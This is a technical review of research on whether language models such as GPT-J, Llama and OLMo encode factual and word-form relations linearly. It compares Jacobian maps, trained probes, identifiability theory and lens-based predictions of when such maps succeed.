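The shared design can also produce a map for a relation it has never seen, because it needs only that relation's vector. Christ and colleagues tested this by leaving 20 of the 79 relations out of training. The resulting maps beat guessing the most common object on 15 of the 20 and beat a Jacobian map on 12. However, they succeeded only on relations so close to a training relation that the two maps were practically interchangeable. For a new relation about countries, for example, the network can reuse what it learned from the old ones.

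Arithmetic was the exception. The researchers made 50 relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", each with 101 to 201 facts, and again held out a quarter of them. Over three runs, the average score was 0.992 on the training relations and 0.96 on the held-out relations.

The earlier example of digits round a circle suggests why this is possible. In that example, "plus 3" was a turn by a fixed angle, so anyone who knew the angles for "plus 2" and "plus 4" could work it out. If GPT-J's vectors for numbers and for the names of operations are similarly regular, the network can place "plus 12" between "plus 11" and "plus 13". Relations such as a country's capital, currency and language have no such order, so the network can't place one between the others in this way.

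The vector for the relation does matter. When random vectors replaced the real ones, the network still memorised its training examples, but its accuracy on held-out pairs of numbers fell drastically. So the network uses similarities between the relations rather than treating them just as labels.

These results show that GPT-J's vectors for numbers make addition easy to learn with a linear method. They don't show how GPT-J itself adds, because the network was trained and scored on correct sums, whether or not GPT-J would have given them. A map that describes GPT-J's own calculation would have to match its answers, including the wrong ones.

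### Word forms without the added vector

The first-letter map and the identity group both suggest that some maps work by returning the subject or part of it. This matters most for word forms, where the 2023 maps had some of their highest scores. Xia and Kalita studied these relations in GPT-J and Llama-7B using the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). BATS has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among inflections (such as plurals), derived words (such as "teach" and "teacher"), word meanings (such as synonyms) and general knowledge.

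They computed Jacobians at eight examples, as in 2023, but also tried the matrix without the added vector:

$$\tilde{o} = W_r s$$

This is the scheme Paccanaro and Hinton proposed in 2000, except that the matrix now comes from a language model's derivatives. It needs no scaling factor, because the decoder head normalises its input. Unlike Christ and colleagues, they used the 2023 definition of faithfulness, so their scores measure agreement with the model.

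The matrix alone nearly matched the full map on word forms in GPT-J (90% against 95%) but fell well short of it on other relations. Xia and Kalita conclude that word forms may be "truly linear", while relations of meaning also need a constant that shifts the output towards the right kind of answer. Llama-7B gave similar results, even though it runs attention and the MLP one after the other within each layer, as most models do, while GPT-J runs them in parallel.

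First-token scoring makes the 90% harder to interpret. If the tokeniser splits "righteousness" into "righteous" and "ness", a map that simply returns the adjective gets full credit. Xia and Kalita checked for this by counting what the matrix alone put first for three relations:

| Relation | Correct form | Stem only | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb to noun in "-tion" | 23 | 11 | 9 |
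| Adjective to noun in "-ness" | 7 | 35 | 6 |

They take these counts as a consistent preference for the correct form over the stem. That is true of plurals, where the matrix never returned a bare stem and also gave irregular forms such as "children" and "women". For "-ness", however, the matrix gave the bare adjective in 35 of 48 cases, so a high score on this relation mostly reflects copying.

The subject state comes from one of layers 3 to 9, where the coordinates may not yet mean the same thing as at the final layer. Xia and Kalita found that adding a constant vector to the subject state, without any matrix, can't reproduce the word forms. Even to copy a word, the matrix must therefore at least convert it from the middle layers' coordinates to those the decoder head uses.

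The added vector matters more for prefixes than for other word forms. The 50 answers for "over-" plus an adjective begin with only four different tokens, and those for "un-" begin with seven. A constant vector that favours "over" gets most of the "over-" relation right by itself. The matrix has no constant part, so it would have to produce that token separately from every adjective's hidden state. The full map's better score on these relations doesn't mean it recovers more about the words.

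To find out whether the results depend on English grammar, Xia and Kalita tested plurals and the colours of things in eight other languages with Llama-7B. Averaged over German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the scores were:

| Relation | Matrix alone | Full map |
|---|---|---|
| Noun to plural | 56% | 68% |
| Thing to colour | 19% | 70% |

For colours, adding the constant vector $b_r$ to the subject state without using the matrix scored 45%, more than twice the score of the matrix alone. This may be partly because there are few common colours, so a constant that favours one of them is often right. The results for plurals only partly support the main claim. The matrix alone achieves most of the full map's score but falls 12 points short of it, compared with five points for word forms in English. Both scores for plurals are also much lower than those for English word forms.

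### Testing linearity with pairs of words

A map from subject to object is not the only way to define a linear relation. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, start from pairs. They call a relation linearly encoded if there are two matrices, $L$ and $R$, such that

$$L e_1 + R e_2 = 0 \quad \text{exactly when the two words are related}$$

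Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the vectors of the two words. If $R$ is minus the identity matrix, this becomes $e_2 = L e_1$, the matrix-only map. With other choices of $R$, both matrices can discard information, so the definition tests whether two words belong together without requiring the first to determine the second.

Real relations rarely fit exactly, so they measure how far a relation is from fitting. For $p$ related pairs, the error is

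$$\frac{1}{p}\min_{L,R}\sum_{\text{related}} \lVert L e_1 + R e_2\rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert L e_1 + R e_2\rVert^2 \geq 1 \text{ for every unrelated pair}$$

Without the condition on unrelated pairs, setting both matrices to zero would always give a perfect score. An error of zero means the matrices perfectly separate related pairs from unrelated ones.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so they restrict the matrices. They join the two vectors of each related pair end to end and find the perpendicular directions $u_i$ along which these joined vectors vary, with singular values $\sigma_i$. The matrices may only stretch or shrink those directions. If $x_i$ is the square of the stretch along $u_i$, the task becomes

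$$\min_x \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i (u_i \cdot v)^2 x_i \geq 1 \text{ for every unrelated pair } v, \quad x_i \geq 0$$

The problem is now linear in $x$, so standard linear-programming software can solve it. Matrices excluded by the restriction might achieve a lower error than the reported matrix.

They extended BATS to at least 100 related pairs per relation. To get unrelated pairs, they combined every first word in a relation with every second word and took all the combinations that weren't on the list of related pairs. The vectors came from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, and from RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two language models that read a text in both directions. The average errors were:

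| Type of relation | GloVe | RoBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Derived words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.455 |
| Word meanings | 0.920 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues conclude that all three models encode word forms linearly, and that relations with several correct answers are harder to encode. The error for part-whole relations is above 1 in every model, while the error for opposites is about 0.33.

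The zeros would probably appear with random vectors too. GloVe's vectors have 300 coordinates, and a typical word-form relation has 100 to 200 pairs. If the first words' vectors are linearly independent, as 200 random vectors with 300 coordinates almost certainly are, some matrix $L$ sends each one to the negative of its partner's vector. If $R$ is the identity, every related pair then gives exactly zero. An unrelated pair gives the nonzero difference between two words' vectors, and multiplying both matrices by a large enough number raises its size above 1. RoBERTa's and ModernBERT's vectors have more coordinates, which makes a perfect fit even easier.

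The errors for relations with several answers are partly built into the definition as well. Suppose the data link India to Hindi and English, and Britain to English but not to Hindi. For any vectors and any matrices,

$$L e_{\text{Britain}} + R e_{\text{Hindi}} = (L e_{\text{Britain}} + R e_{\text{English}}) - (L e_{\text{India}} + R e_{\text{English}}) + (L e_{\text{India}} + R e_{\text{Hindi}})$$

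The left side has a length of at least 1 because the pair is unrelated. The lengths of the three brackets therefore add up to at least 1, so their squares add up to at least 1/3. The average error over these three related pairs is therefore at least 1/9, whatever the language model has learned. Relations such as parts and wholes are likely to contain many such combinations.

Nedumpozhimana and colleagues do not report a comparison with random vectors or a test on word pairs left out of the fit. Xia and Kalita tested their matrices on new words, so their results for plurals are much better evidence that a model treats a word form linearly. Rerunning the linear program with random vectors would show how much of the difference between word forms and other relations comes from the models and how much comes from the number and arrangement of the pairs.

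## A formal definition and a trained alternative to the Jacobian, 2025 to 2026

The linear program for word pairs tested a definition of linearity that even random vectors could probably satisfy. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, instead define a linear relation in terms of a language model's own states and output probabilities. They start from the model's last step:

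$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $x$ is any text, $f(x)$ is the final-layer state at its last token (after the decoder head's normalisation), and $g(y)$ is the decoder head's row for token $y$. Let $q$ be the words that express a relation, such as "plays the", and let $xq$ be the text $x$ followed by $q$. The relation is linear if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

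$$f(xq) = W f(x) + b \quad \text{for every text } x$$

The state after "Miles Davis plays the" must therefore be an affine function of the state after "Miles Davis". The function's output only has to match the later state within a chosen subspace, such as the directions along which the rows for "trumpet", "guitar" and other instruments differ. The rest of the state doesn't affect which instrument scores highest.

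This definition is stricter than the 2023 test in some ways. The equation must hold exactly for every text, including strings of nonsense. Both states also come from the final layer, whereas Hernandez and colleagues took the subject state from an intermediate one. The definition is looser in that $W$ can be any matrix and needn't come from derivatives. It can hold at the final layer, where the Jacobian is zero, because it requires the two states to correspond but doesn't require the model to compute one from the other.

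### Matching probabilities or only the top answer

A linear relation in this sense implies that a simple probe can reproduce the model's answers. The score of token $y$ after the full prompt is

$$f(xq)\cdot g(y) = \left(W f(x) + b\right)\cdot g(y) = w_y \cdot f(x) + c_y$$

with $w_y = W^\top g(y)$ and $c_y = b\cdot g(y)$. If $Y$ is a list of possible answers, such as a set of instruments, then the model's probabilities within that list are

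$$p(y \mid xq;\, Y) = \frac{e^{w_y\cdot f(x) + c_y}}{\sum_{y'\in Y} e^{w_{y'}\cdot f(x) + c_{y'}}}$$

This is a softmax classifier applied to the state for the subject alone. Strict linearity requires the classifier to reproduce the model's probabilities. A weaker version requires only that its top answer match the model's, as the 2023 faithfulness score does. Neither version requires the model's answers to be correct.

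### Why equivalent models share their linear relations

Two models can have different internal states and still give every text the same probabilities. Suppose the states of the second model are those of the first multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, and its token vectors change to compensate:

$$\tilde f(x) = A f(x), \qquad \tilde g(y) = (A^{-1})^\top g(y)$$

The matrices cancel in the dot product, so every score stays the same. If a relation is linear in the first model, then in the second

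$$\tilde f(xq) = A\left(W f(x) + b\right) = A W A^{-1} \tilde f(x) + A b$$

The relation is still linear, with $AWA^{-1}$ in place of $W$ and $Ab$ in place of $b$. Take a matrix $W$ that swaps two coordinates and a matrix $A$ that doubles the first:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AWA^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

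In the first model, $W$ takes the subject's state (1, 2) to (2, 1). In the second, the subject's state is (2, 2), and the new matrix takes it to (4, 1), which is $A$ times (2, 1). The same argument works in reverse, using $A^{-1}$, so either both models have the linear relation or neither does.

Roeder and colleagues had shown in 2021 that two models with the same probabilities must be related in this way if their states have the same number of dimensions and a diversity condition holds. The condition requires both the states $f(x)$ and the differences between token vectors to span the whole space. A model's state can then be calculated from the log-odds of the possible next tokens, so a linear relation amounts to a rule about the model's output. For example, the log-odds of "trumpet" against "guitar" after "Miles Davis plays the" must be a fixed affine function of the log-odds of the words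 that could come straight after "Miles Davis".

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that have different numbers of dimensions or don't meet the diversity condition. In their three-token example, the token vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of the state adds the same amount to all three scores, so it has no effect on the probabilities. A second model could distort that coordinate in any way, even nonlinearly, without changing its output.

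Such a distortion can destroy a linear relation. Suppose that three subjects have first coordinates of 0, 1 and 2 and are otherwise alike, and that adding the query moves this number into the second coordinate, where it determines the answer. The relation is linear. If another model squares the first coordinate of every state, the subjects have first coordinates of 0, 1 and 4, but the second coordinates that determine the answers are still 0, 1 and 2. No affine function maps the first set of numbers to the second.

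Marconato and colleagues prove that if two models give the same probabilities, an invertible linear map always relates the parts of their states that affect those probabilities. A relation is therefore linear in all such models or in none, as long as $W$ reads only from that part of the subject's state and the chosen answer directions lie in the corresponding part of the token space. This rules out the example with squares.

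GPT-J has about 50,000 token vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so their differences probably span the space and meet that half of the diversity condition. The requirement that the two models have exactly the same probabilities is harder to meet. If the first token vector in the example were (1.001, 0) instead of (1, 0), the differences would span both dimensions, but changing the first coordinate of a state by 1 would change the log-odds by only 0.001. Two models could therefore have almost the same probabilities but very different states.

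Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not learn the same distribution, partly because the number of dimensions limits what they can represent. Their theorem also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. It therefore doesn't explain why GPT-J and LLaMA-13B tend to find the same relations hard.

The theorem doesn't cover intermediate layers either. A designer could apply an invertible nonlinear function to a model's states after layer 9 and undo it at the start of layer 10. The output would not change, but a map that worked on the old layer-9 states might fail on the new ones. Nearly all the maps in the 2023 experiments read from intermediate layers, so their success depends on the particular model's internal states, which its output probabilities don't determine.

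The theorem also doesn't explain why linear relations arise, a question Marconato and colleagues leave to future work. They point out that plots of real models often show parallel differences between word vectors, even though equivalent models needn't share this pattern. Training or architecture may therefore favour some of the equivalent models over others.

### A probe trained on the model's own probabilities

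Valer and colleagues tested the softmax form of the definition on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They applied it to properties of whole sentences:

| Property | Sentences | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 9,542 | 20 |
| Tense | 10,000 | 3 |
| Subjectivity (opinion or fact) | 8,090 | 2 |
| Truth | 9,123 | 2 |

One of the sentences in the truth set is "The capital city of Laos is Vienna." To get the model's own answer, they gave it an instruction with the allowed options, then the sentence, then a cue such as "Truthfulness:", and recorded the probability $p_i$ of each option. They then trained the probe to produce probabilities $r_i$ as close as possible to $p_i$, using only the model's hidden state for the sentence by itself. They trained on 80% of the sentences and tested on the rest.

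The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the $N$ sentences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{y\in Y} p_i(y)\,\log\frac{p_i(y)}{r_i(y)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the model gives "past" 90% and "present" and "future" 5% each. If the probe gives them 60%, 20% and 20%, the divergence is 0.23 (with natural logarithms). If it gives 83%, 8.5% and 8.5%, the divergence is 0.02. The top answer is "past" in both cases, so both count as correct under the weaker version.

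Training on probabilities makes a large difference to the strict version. Valer and colleagues also trained a linear SVM on Llama's top answers. For tense, the SVM agreed with Llama about as often as the probe did (0.94 against 0.95), but its divergence was 0.76, compared with 0.02 for the probe.

The probe needs no correct labels, which makes it easy to apply to new text. It is also faster to fit than the Jacobian map. Testing the probe at every layer took about 40 minutes per relation, not much longer than the map took for a single layer.

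The formal definition puts the question after the text, but Valer and colleagues put the instruction first, so the model can use the question while processing the sentence. The probe uses a state from a run without the instruction. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence against linearity than it would be under the formal definition.

### Answers that barely vary

A model that gives the same answer to every sentence is trivially linear, because a probe can ignore the sentence and return a constant. Valer and colleagues check for this with a collapse score:

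$$C = 1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)}$$

$H$ is entropy, scaled to be 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the average answer, and $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the individual answers. If a model gives "true" a probability of 1 for half the sentences and "false" a probability of 1 for the rest, the average answer is 50–50 and $C = 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. If it gives 50–50 for every sentence, or always gives "true" a probability of 1, then $C = 1$.

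We can also use the score to calculate the divergence of the best constant guess, which is the average answer. This divergence is $H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$ in scaled units, or $(1 - C)\ln k$ with $k$ options and natural logarithms. The table compares it with the divergences that Valer and colleagues report for middle layers. For their random baseline, they trained a probe on states shuffled among the sentences.

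| Model and property | Collapse score | Constant guess | Shuffled probe | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.46 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama, tense | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Llama, subjectivity | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Llama, truth | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Gemma, language | 0.22 | 2.34 | 6.16 | 2.19 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.23 |
| Gemma, subjectivity | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
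| Gemma, truth | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.42 |

The probe is far better than a constant guess on all four properties for Llama, but only on tense for Gemma. Gemma's language probe clearly beats the shuffled one but barely beats a constant guess. It has 2,304 weights for each of 20 languages and was trained on about 7,600 sentences, so it may be overfitting and giving confident wrong answers on new sentences. A probe with stronger limits on its weights might do better, so these results don't show that the linear structure is missing.

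The strict version also tends to do worse in the last layers, where the divergence often rises even though the top answers still agree. In Llama, the probe can detect language and tense in early layers, but its scores for subjectivity and truth peak in the middle layers.

### Comparing the probe with the Jacobian map

For top answers, Valer and colleagues report F1 scores against the model's own answers, again at middle layers:

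| Model and property | Shuffled probe | Jacobian map | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, language | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Llama, tense | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Llama, subjectivity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Llama, truth | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Gemma, language | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, tense | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Gemma, subjectivity | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, truth | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

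The probe agrees closely with both models on tense and truth. It also reproduces errors that Llama makes on subjectivity, where it scores 0.88 against Llama's answers but only 0.63 against the correct labels, the same score Llama gets. The Jacobian map does as well as the probe only on truth, where it does slightly better for Gemma.

Several of the eight comparisons can't support Valer and colleagues' conclusion that the map misses linear structure. In the subjectivity task, Gemma gives nearly the same answer for every sentence, so there is little to detect. The probe's score of 0.50 there could mean almost perfect agreement with Gemma rather than chance. If F1 is averaged over the two answers, and both Gemma and the probe nearly always answer "fact", the score is close to 1 for "fact" and 0 for "opinion", which averages to about 0.50. The probe's 0.39 against the correct labels fits this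 explanation, since a constant answer would get that score if 64% of the labels matched it.

The map also needed a different prompt, which seems to have changed the models' answers. Valer and colleagues found that Llama was strongly biased towards "False" on subjectivity, and Gemma towards "Arabic" and "Swahili" on language. When a model's answers vary so little, comparing the map's output with them is a weak test of the map. Llama's result for language may have the same problem, though they don't mention it. The map scores 0.36 against Llama's answers but only 0.06 against the correct labels, so Llama was probably often wrong with that prompt.

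Tense is therefore the best evidence that the map missed something. For Llama, the best scaling factor was 5, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have helped. Gemma's best value was 2.5, so the limit on the values tried doesn't explain its result.

The map may also fail on tense because the Jacobian captures only the influence of one state, at the end of the sentence. To identify the tense of "I will be going to the concert", a model can attend directly to "will". The last state may also contain the tense in a form that a probe can read, but changing that state would have little effect on the answer. To judge whether the sentence about Laos is true, the model has to read it to the end, so the last token is a natural place for the result. If this explanation is right, the map correctly measured that the model wasn't using the linear structure in the last state, and poor approximation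 wasn't the cause of the failure. Editing the last state and checking whether the answer changes would test this.

The probe may have succeeded by learning cues from its training sentences that the model doesn't use. Shuffling the states shows only that they contain some information about the answers. Determining whether the probe recognises tense or just detects the word "will" would require a control designed to preserve that shortcut.

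### From sentences to facts about entities

These results only partly carry over to facts about people and companies. A sentence's words show its language and tense, but Miles Davis's name doesn't show which instrument he played. Judging truth is closer to factual recall, because the model needs stored information about the capital of Laos to reject Vienna. But the sentence supplies a candidate answer, so the task is recognition rather than recall. The training and test data are also split by sentence, so the same country may appear in both.

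The number of possible answers matters even more. With 20 languages, the probe has roughly 380 training sentences per language. In a relation such as company to chief executive, a test company's answer would almost never be the top answer for any training sentence. The softmax probe has a separate weight vector for each answer, so it could learn about that chief executive only from the small probabilities the model assigns to the name for other companies.

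Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem by training one matrix of rank 512 for each relation to predict the decoder head's row for the answer, $D_t$, from the subject state $s$:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \cos\left(W s + b,\; D_t\right)$$

The rows already exist for the whole vocabulary, so this probe can output an answer that never appeared in its training data. Its accuracy on T-REx was a little over half, well below the 0.90 to 0.95 that Valer and colleagues found for tense and truth. However, their probe only had to match the model's choice from a short list.

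There is still no evidence that a trained probe succeeds where a Jacobian map fails for the same facts in the same model. Researchers could test this by fitting both with the same entities, prompts and answer options, and scoring both against the model's own answers.

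## Predicting from the subject alone whether a map will work, 2026

Fitting a map or probe for each new relation takes work, and a failure doesn't show whether the relation or the method caused it. In an October 2026 preprint, Rohweder and colleagues used the subjects' hidden states, read without any question about the relation, to try to predict which maps would succeed. They suggest that a map works when the answer is salient, meaning that the subject's name alone makes the model likely to mention it. To measure salience, they adapted the Jacobian lens, a readout that Anthropic researchers had published in July.

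### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced this lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Like the 2023 maps, it replaces a model's later layers with an averaged Jacobian, but the average covers general text instead of prompts about one relation:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right]$$

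Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $l$, and $L$ is the final layer. The average runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, every token $t$ in them, and every token $t'$ from $t$ onwards. To read a hidden state, the experimenter multiplies it by $J_l$ and passes the result to the decoder head. This method adds no vector, so it has no anchor. The output is a ranking of the tokens that the hidden state makes more likely, on average, immediately or later in the text.

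If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but at earlier layers the Jacobian lens gives recognisable words where the logit lens gives fragments. In roughly the first third of the network, both give mostly noise. The Jacobian lens returns only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black".

One of the experiments bears directly on facts. The lens assigns each token a direction in the space of hidden states. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "France" and "China". The experimenters measure how much of each direction a hidden state contains and exchange the two amounts:

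$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. Gurnee and colleagues made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token over a band of middle layers. When the prompt asked for France's capital, language or continent, the model gave China's instead. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the expected answer first 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It worked best for countries, and it tended to fail when the original concept's direction was weak in the hidden state.

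Edits that invert a relational map need a different matrix for each relation. Here, one pair of directions works for several relations, which suggests that the model represents the country in a form that doesn't depend on the question.

It's less clear how much ordinary recall depends on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at each token, apart from those for tokens the model was about to produce. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, and Anthropic concludes in its summary that the model doesn't need these directions to recall simple facts. But on TriviaQA, where the model must write the answer, Sonnet's score fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Completing "Miles Davis plays the" is more like TriviaQA, because the prompt doesn't list any options.

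An averaged Jacobian may seem a poor substitute for a map trained on data, but in one case the two are the same. If $x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, then by Stein's lemma

$$\mathbb{E}[g'(x)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)\,g(x)]}{\sigma_x^2}$$

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope that linear regression would find. For $g = \tanh$ and a standard normal $x$, both are about 0.61. If $x$ is always −1 or 1, as in the earlier example, the average derivative is 0.42 and the regression slope is 0.76. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar identity to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and describes how they differ when the data aren't normally distributed. The subjects of one relation may well form clusters, such as footballers and tennis players, so a Jacobian map and a trained probe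 can differ even with unlimited examples.

### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues wanted a readout of what a model associates with one particular entity. They use the prompt "{} is known for" and fill the gap with reference entities of the same type as the subject, such as other countries if the subject is a country. For each reference entity $i$, they take the Jacobian $J_i$ of the state at the end of the prompt with respect to the entity's own hidden state $s_i$. They then define two versions of the lens for an entity $e$:

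$$\text{contrastive: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(s_e - s_i), \qquad \text{noncontrastive: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i s_e$$

The contrastive version is the first-order expansion behind the relational maps with its anchor removed, so it needs no scaling factor. It should pick out what distinguishes Russia from Spain and Italy, such as "vodka" or "Kremlin", while the noncontrastive version can also return "Europe".

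Subtracting the references can delete the answer. In a test on people's native languages, 69 of 100 people were French speakers. Rohweder and colleagues set aside eight French speakers and eight others as references, and recorded how highly each lens ranked the token "French" for the remaining 61 French speakers. The table gives the median rank:

| Reference entities | Contrastive | Noncontrastive |
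|---|---|---|
| 8 people who don't speak French | 47 | 64 |
| 8 entities from other relations | 102 | 70 |
| 4 French speakers and 4 others | 115 | 82 |
| 8 French speakers | 665 | 55 |

If a French speaker's hidden state adds 3 points to the score of "French" and the references' states also add 3 points on average, the subtraction leaves zero. The last row confirms that the subtraction is responsible, since the noncontrastive lens gets its best result on the same eight French speakers.

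For the 23 people who speak other languages, the effect reverses. The contrastive lens typically ranks the model's answer about 6th with French references and about 93rd with the other references. No set of references can therefore be neutral for every relation. Rohweder and colleagues prefer the noncontrastive lens for this reason, although their main result uses the contrastive one.

Even in the best case, "French" ranks 47th, so the entity lens is a poor way to find out which language someone speaks. It is useful for measuring how high the answer ranks before anyone asks the question.

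### Twenty-eight relations in OLMo 3

The main experiment covers the 28 relations from the 2023 dataset whose subjects are named entities. It leaves out relations about verbs or occupations, for which "is known for" makes little sense. For each subject, Rohweder and colleagues got the model's own answer from a prompt with eight completed examples of the relation, then looked up that answer's rank in the entity lens at layer 17. The score for a relation is

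$$A_r = -\,\text{median}_e\, \log_{10}(\text{rank of the model's answer for } e)$$

so −1 corresponds to a typical rank of 10, and −4 to a typical rank of 10,000. Here are ten of the relations, with the scores converted back to ranks:

| Relation | Faithfulness of the map | Typical rank in the entity lens | Subjects per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 0.89 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 7 | 1.0 |
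| Athlete to sport | 0.95 | 17 | 63.6 |
| Landmark to continent | 0.92 | 270 | 189.4 |
| Person to occupation | 0.71 | 550 | 26.5 |
| Star to constellation | 0.47 | 3,200 | 11.7 |
| Person to father | 0.07 | 5,100 | 1.0 |
| Person to university | 0.59 | 24,000 | 1.3 |
| President to year of birth | 0.74 | 28,000 | 1.3 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.05 | 32,000 | 1.0 |

Across all 28 relations, the rank correlation between faithfulness and the lens score is 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.87 by the same approximation as before. This interval overlaps with the one for the correlation between faithfulness and how often the objects appear in the training data, so it isn't certain that the lens score predicts faithfulness better than frequency does.

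The correlation rises to 0.76 after controlling for the number of subjects per object, and to 0.78 after also controlling for how likely the model is to produce the answer token in general text, so it isn't just a result of some relations having fewer possible answers or more common ones. Eleven of the relations are about people, but leaving out any one type of subject still gives a correlation between 0.70 and 0.80. Rohweder and colleagues did not control for how often the facts appear in the training data.

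Most of the correlation comes from a difference between two groups of relations. In 13 relations, the model's answer typically ranks in the lens's top 100, and 11 of those 13 maps have a faithfulness of at least 0.80. Of the other 15 maps, only the one for continents does that well. Within the two groups, the correlations calculated from the published scores are only about 0.2 and 0.4. Some drop is inevitable with a narrower range of scores, but the lens is clearly better at identifying which maps will work than at predicting how badly the others will do. Among relations where the answer typically ranks below 20,000th, faithfulness ranges from 0.05 to 0.74.

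The result also depends on how the experimenters score two relations about presidents' years. Their original scoring compared blank spaces for these years and gave a correlation of 0.42. They were clearly right to correct it, but 28 points is so little data that rescoring two relations changed the correlation substantially.

Rohweder and colleagues write that they can predict faithfulness without using the relation at all. This is true of the lens, which is calculated without a relational prompt or list of objects. But the score compares the lens with the model's answers to questions about the relation, so an experimenter could use the score to decide whether a map is worth fitting only after asking the model those questions.

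### Results in seven models

They repeated the comparison on six other models and included the logit lens, which needs no Jacobian. The table gives each readout's correlation with faithfulness:

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Noncontrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
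| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Both entity lenses correlate positively with whether the map works in every model, and the data don't show that either predicts better than the other in any model. But the logit lens predicts better than they do in Qwen3 8B, slightly better in GPT-J and about as well in Mistral. The entity lenses' correlation is weakest in GPT-J, the model used for most of the 2023 results.

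The logit lens also uses no information about the relation, so its results are consistent with the salience explanation and, if anything, make it more credible. The entity lens and the relational maps both depend on averaged Jacobians, so they could succeed and fail together because Jacobians are better approximations for some kinds of subject. The logit lens doesn't use Jacobians, so it avoids this problem. However, its results call into question whether predicting faithfulness requires an entity lens at all.

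Rohweder and colleagues also tried a more general measure of what the subject's state contains, Geva and colleagues' attribute rate, which is the share of top logit-lens tokens that appear in Wikipedia text about the subject. Its correlation with faithfulness was near zero or negative in all seven models, so having more facts about a person in the state evidently doesn't help a map find a particular one, such as who his mother is.

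The Qwen3 8B result needs some caution because Rohweder and colleagues changed the prompt after seeing a correlation of only 0.34. They noticed that hidden states at the very start of the text were unusually large, put a line break before the subject, and got 0.66. The prompts for three other models, including GPT-J, also have the line break. Rohweder and colleagues had a technical reason for the change and did not pick the wording with the highest correlation. Even so, the eight wordings they tried gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73, so a single neutral prompt is an unreliable measure of what a model associates with a name.

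### Very few answers and nearly unique ones

The largest departures from the trend in OLMo 3 come from relations with very few answers and relations in which almost every subject has its own. Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts faithfulness from the lens score. Three maps do much better than the line predicts:

| Relation | Difference from predicted faithfulness |
|---|---|
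| First name to gender | +0.29 |
| Person to university | +0.26 |
| Landmark to continent | +0.24 |
| Company to chief executive | −0.26 |
| Person to mother | −0.30 |
| Person to father | −0.38 |

People don't usually describe the name Giovanni as "known for" being male, so the lens ranks the model's answer low. The map can still succeed because its anchor already favours words for gender, and the subject term only has to determine which of two such words ranks higher. The university relation belongs in this group only because so many of its answers start with the same token, "University".

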